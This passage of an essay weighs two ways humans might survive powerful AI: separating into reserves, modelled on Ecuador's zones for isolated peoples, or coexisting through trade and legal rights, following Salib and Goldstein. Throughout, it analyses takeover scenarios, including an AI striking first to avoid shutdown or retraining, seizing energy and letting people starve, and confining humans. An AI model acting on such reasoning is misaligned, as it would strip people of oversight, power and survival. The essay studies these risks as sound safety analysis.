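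In 1999 Ecuador permanently banned oil drilling and other extraction in a zone for the Tagaeri and Taromenane peoples, but it did not set the zone's boundary until 2007, when it added a ten-kilometre buffer. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *For the First Time, the I/A Court H.R. Rules on the Scope* (2025), a statement on its ruling against Ecuador, describes this history. The court thought the zone and its buffer could be an effective safeguard, but found that the state had failed to keep intruders out. Oil drilling sites had spread into prohibited areas, according to International IDEA's *Ecuador declared responsible for rights violations against Indigenous Peoples in voluntary isolation* (2025).

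The people also moved around, but the boundary was fixed. One company argued that it could drill in a field just outside the buffer, despite evidence of isolated people there. The court said Ecuador needed a way to enlarge the zone when necessary. It has since considered similar complaints against Peru. Mongabay's *Peru faces hearing over threats to uncontacted Indigenous groups in the Amazon* (2026) described those complaints before a hearing in September.

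Outsiders who keep their distance may also fail to notice when something is wrong. On 16 November 2026, about 20 isolated Awá approached a village of the Guajajara, another Indigenous people, in northeastern Brazil. Some looked very thin, and they asked for yams before returning to the forest, but nobody knows whether they came because they were hungry. In Mongabay's *Rare encounter with isolated Indigenous Awá people in Brazil exposes vulnerability* (2026), a researcher from Survival International said that the Awá there had not made such close contact for decades.

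These cases resemble a world in which several AIs differ in how much they care about people. A government with some concern for isolated peoples tries to hold back ranchers and miners who care less. But isolated peoples also have prosecutors, journalists and campaigners working for them, whereas people facing AIs might have no allies stronger than themselves. On the other hand, people could tell an AI exactly what they needed, and contact with it wouldn't expose them to new diseases.

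### Trade, law and usefulness

To coexist with people, an AI needs a reason to tolerate them nearby. In ecology, mutualism is a relationship in which two species benefit each other, as honeybees and almond growers do. Others, such as swimmers and jellyfish, mostly avoid each other because fighting isn't worth the trouble. Indifference is even more common. People, for example, pay no attention to most of the plankton in the sea.

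Very few pairs of species end with one wiping out the other, but this is weak evidence that people and AI would coexist, because most of those pairs hardly compete for space. People were indifferent to many forest animals until somebody wanted the land for pasture. A more capable AI could more easily avoid harming people, and more easily destroy them. But ignoring them would take no effort, and an AI that ignored people could still overheat the planet.

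Mutualism lasts only while each side is useful to the other. If machines could pollinate almonds more cheaply, growers would stop renting hives. Bees could still live in the wild if nobody wanted the land for something else. Likewise, the survival of people who were no longer useful to an AI would depend on whether it had another use for the resources that kept them alive.

Salib and Goldstein argue that the law could encourage a peaceful relationship before then. At present, an AI is its owner's property, and the owner can switch it off or retrain it if it has the wrong goals. So a capable AI with such goals has a reason to attack first, which gives people a reason to attack even sooner. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side gets 3,000 if both hold back and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking,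 whatever the other does. A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because no court would be left to enforce it against the winner.

They propose letting AIs make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damage. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. In the model, each exchange gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 exchanges each has gained more than the 5,000 it could get from a surprise attack. Peace is then the better choice, unless one side expects the other to attack anyway.

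The model leaves out impatience, which Salib and Goldstein say would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed. But if the value of each successive exchange falls by more than 0.06%, the total value never reaches 5,000, however long trade continues. With one exchange a day, an AI can value gains a year away up to about 20% less than gains today and still prefer peace, but with one exchange a month, the limit is about 0.7%.

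Trade also requires people to have something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would do better to seize the world's power supply and let people starve, since people and computers both need energy. An AI short of computer chips might pay people to do work that would otherwise occupy its chips. That would protect people for a while, but an AI with plenty of energy could use some of it to make more chips.

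The blogger guive, in *The case for AI property rights*, thinks that property rights could protect people even after their work had lost all value. The other 49 American states could easily overpower Alaska and take its roughly $1 trillion in wealth. According to guive, they don't mainly because nobody would feel that their property was safe afterward. If AIs owned property under the same laws as people, an AI that helped rob people would have to worry about being robbed next.

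The argument requires many AIs that can't coordinate perfectly. A single dominant AI would have no other AIs to fear, and AIs with perfect coordination could agree to rob only people. In January 2026, guive gave only a 5–10% chance that AI would rapidly improve itself through better software alone. Guive expected progress to be held back because the AI would have a fixed supply of chips and would have to produce all its own new training data.

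The removal of the Cherokee is a historical counterexample. In the 1830s, the United States drove them from their land despite its treaties with them, and white landowners kept trusting their own deeds. guive replies that the removals hurt the United States because other tribes became less willing to negotiate. The settlers still kept the land, however. Yudkowsky notes in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little* that Native Americans' work was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than the land they lived on.

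Legal rights could also make AIs richer and more dangerous. Salib and Goldstein would make the rights conditional on AIs not using their wealth to become better at harming people. They advise against giving AIs a right to copy or improve themselves, or to keep their abilities secret. An AI that could copy itself freely might soon outnumber people. Secrecy would make it harder for either side to judge who would win a fight, and that uncertainty is one cause of wars. Like a border, these rules protect people only if somebody is strong enough to enforce them.

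### The two strategies under three conditions

| The AI's concern for people | Separation | Coexistence |
|---|---|---|
| None | Lasts until the AI gains by taking the reserve | Lasts while people are useful or can punish harm |
| Weak, with one AI in control | Probably keeps people alive, but perhaps in a shelter | Requires restraint in everything the AI does near people |
| Weak, with rival AIs | Requires every AI to respect the border | Requires every AI to follow the rules |

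If an AI has no concern for people, coexistence protects them better than separation at first, because people who run its power stations have something to bargain with. People in a remote reserve might have nothing it could use except their land. Neither strategy is likely to last once the AI no longer needs people and has a use for the Earth.

If there is a single AI and it cares only weakly about people, separation looks better than coexistence. Once the AI has expanded into space, it can leave the Earth alone without checking whether each new factory will harm somebody. Coexistence would require it to keep making small sacrifices, and some might be larger than it would accept. Under separation, people might still end up in a shelter if the AI cared only about keeping them alive.

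Rival AIs make both strategies harder. If any one of ten AIs could destroy the reserve, and each independently has a 95% chance of respecting it, the chance that all ten respect it is about 60%. The AIs might guard the border together, as the soy traders shared one system for monitoring farms, and they could easily see a factory inside the reserve. A limit on total heat would be harder to enforce, because each AI would get the whole benefit of its own extra factory while the warming affected everyone.

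### Combining them, and the loss of control

Protected territories for isolated peoples often combine separation with coexistence. Ecuador surrounded its protected zone with a buffer where limited economic activity could continue. In Brazil, Guajajara volunteers who share a territory with isolated Awá patrol it and report invasions. While people still had bargaining power, they could similarly use laws and contracts to govern AI on Earth, and use that power to move heavy industry into space. Earth would then already be a reserve if people later stopped being useful to AI.

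A second protection adds little if it is likely to fail for the same reason as the first. Suppose the contracts and the border each have a 40% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, both fail 16% of the time. But suppose each 40% includes a 30% chance that the AI stops caring about people and ignores both protections. If the other failures are independent, the chance of losing both is about 31%. People would gain more from a second protection that didn't rely on the AI's goodwill, such as control over something it needed.

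The strategies can also interfere with each other. People who withdraw to a reserve have less to trade and may find it harder to see what the AIs are doing. Those who stay closely involved keep more influence but are more exposed to accidents and conflict.

A reserve could keep everyone alive and still be a terrible loss. Greenblatt stresses that people who survived a takeover would have lost their power, and that the future would probably be much worse as a result. To keep its position secure, an AI might forbid people to leave the Earth or build another powerful AI. People might live comfortably for centuries without being able to change those rules.

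Isolated peoples have generally chosen to avoid outsiders, and the Inter-American Court treats respect for that choice as a basic principle. An AI, by contrast, might confine people to a reserve without asking them. Even when a people want to be left alone, outsiders can make the most important decisions affecting them. In 2023, Ecuadorians voted to leave the oil in one block of the Amazon underground. The decision helped protect the Tagaeri and Taromenane, isolated peoples who had no part in the vote.
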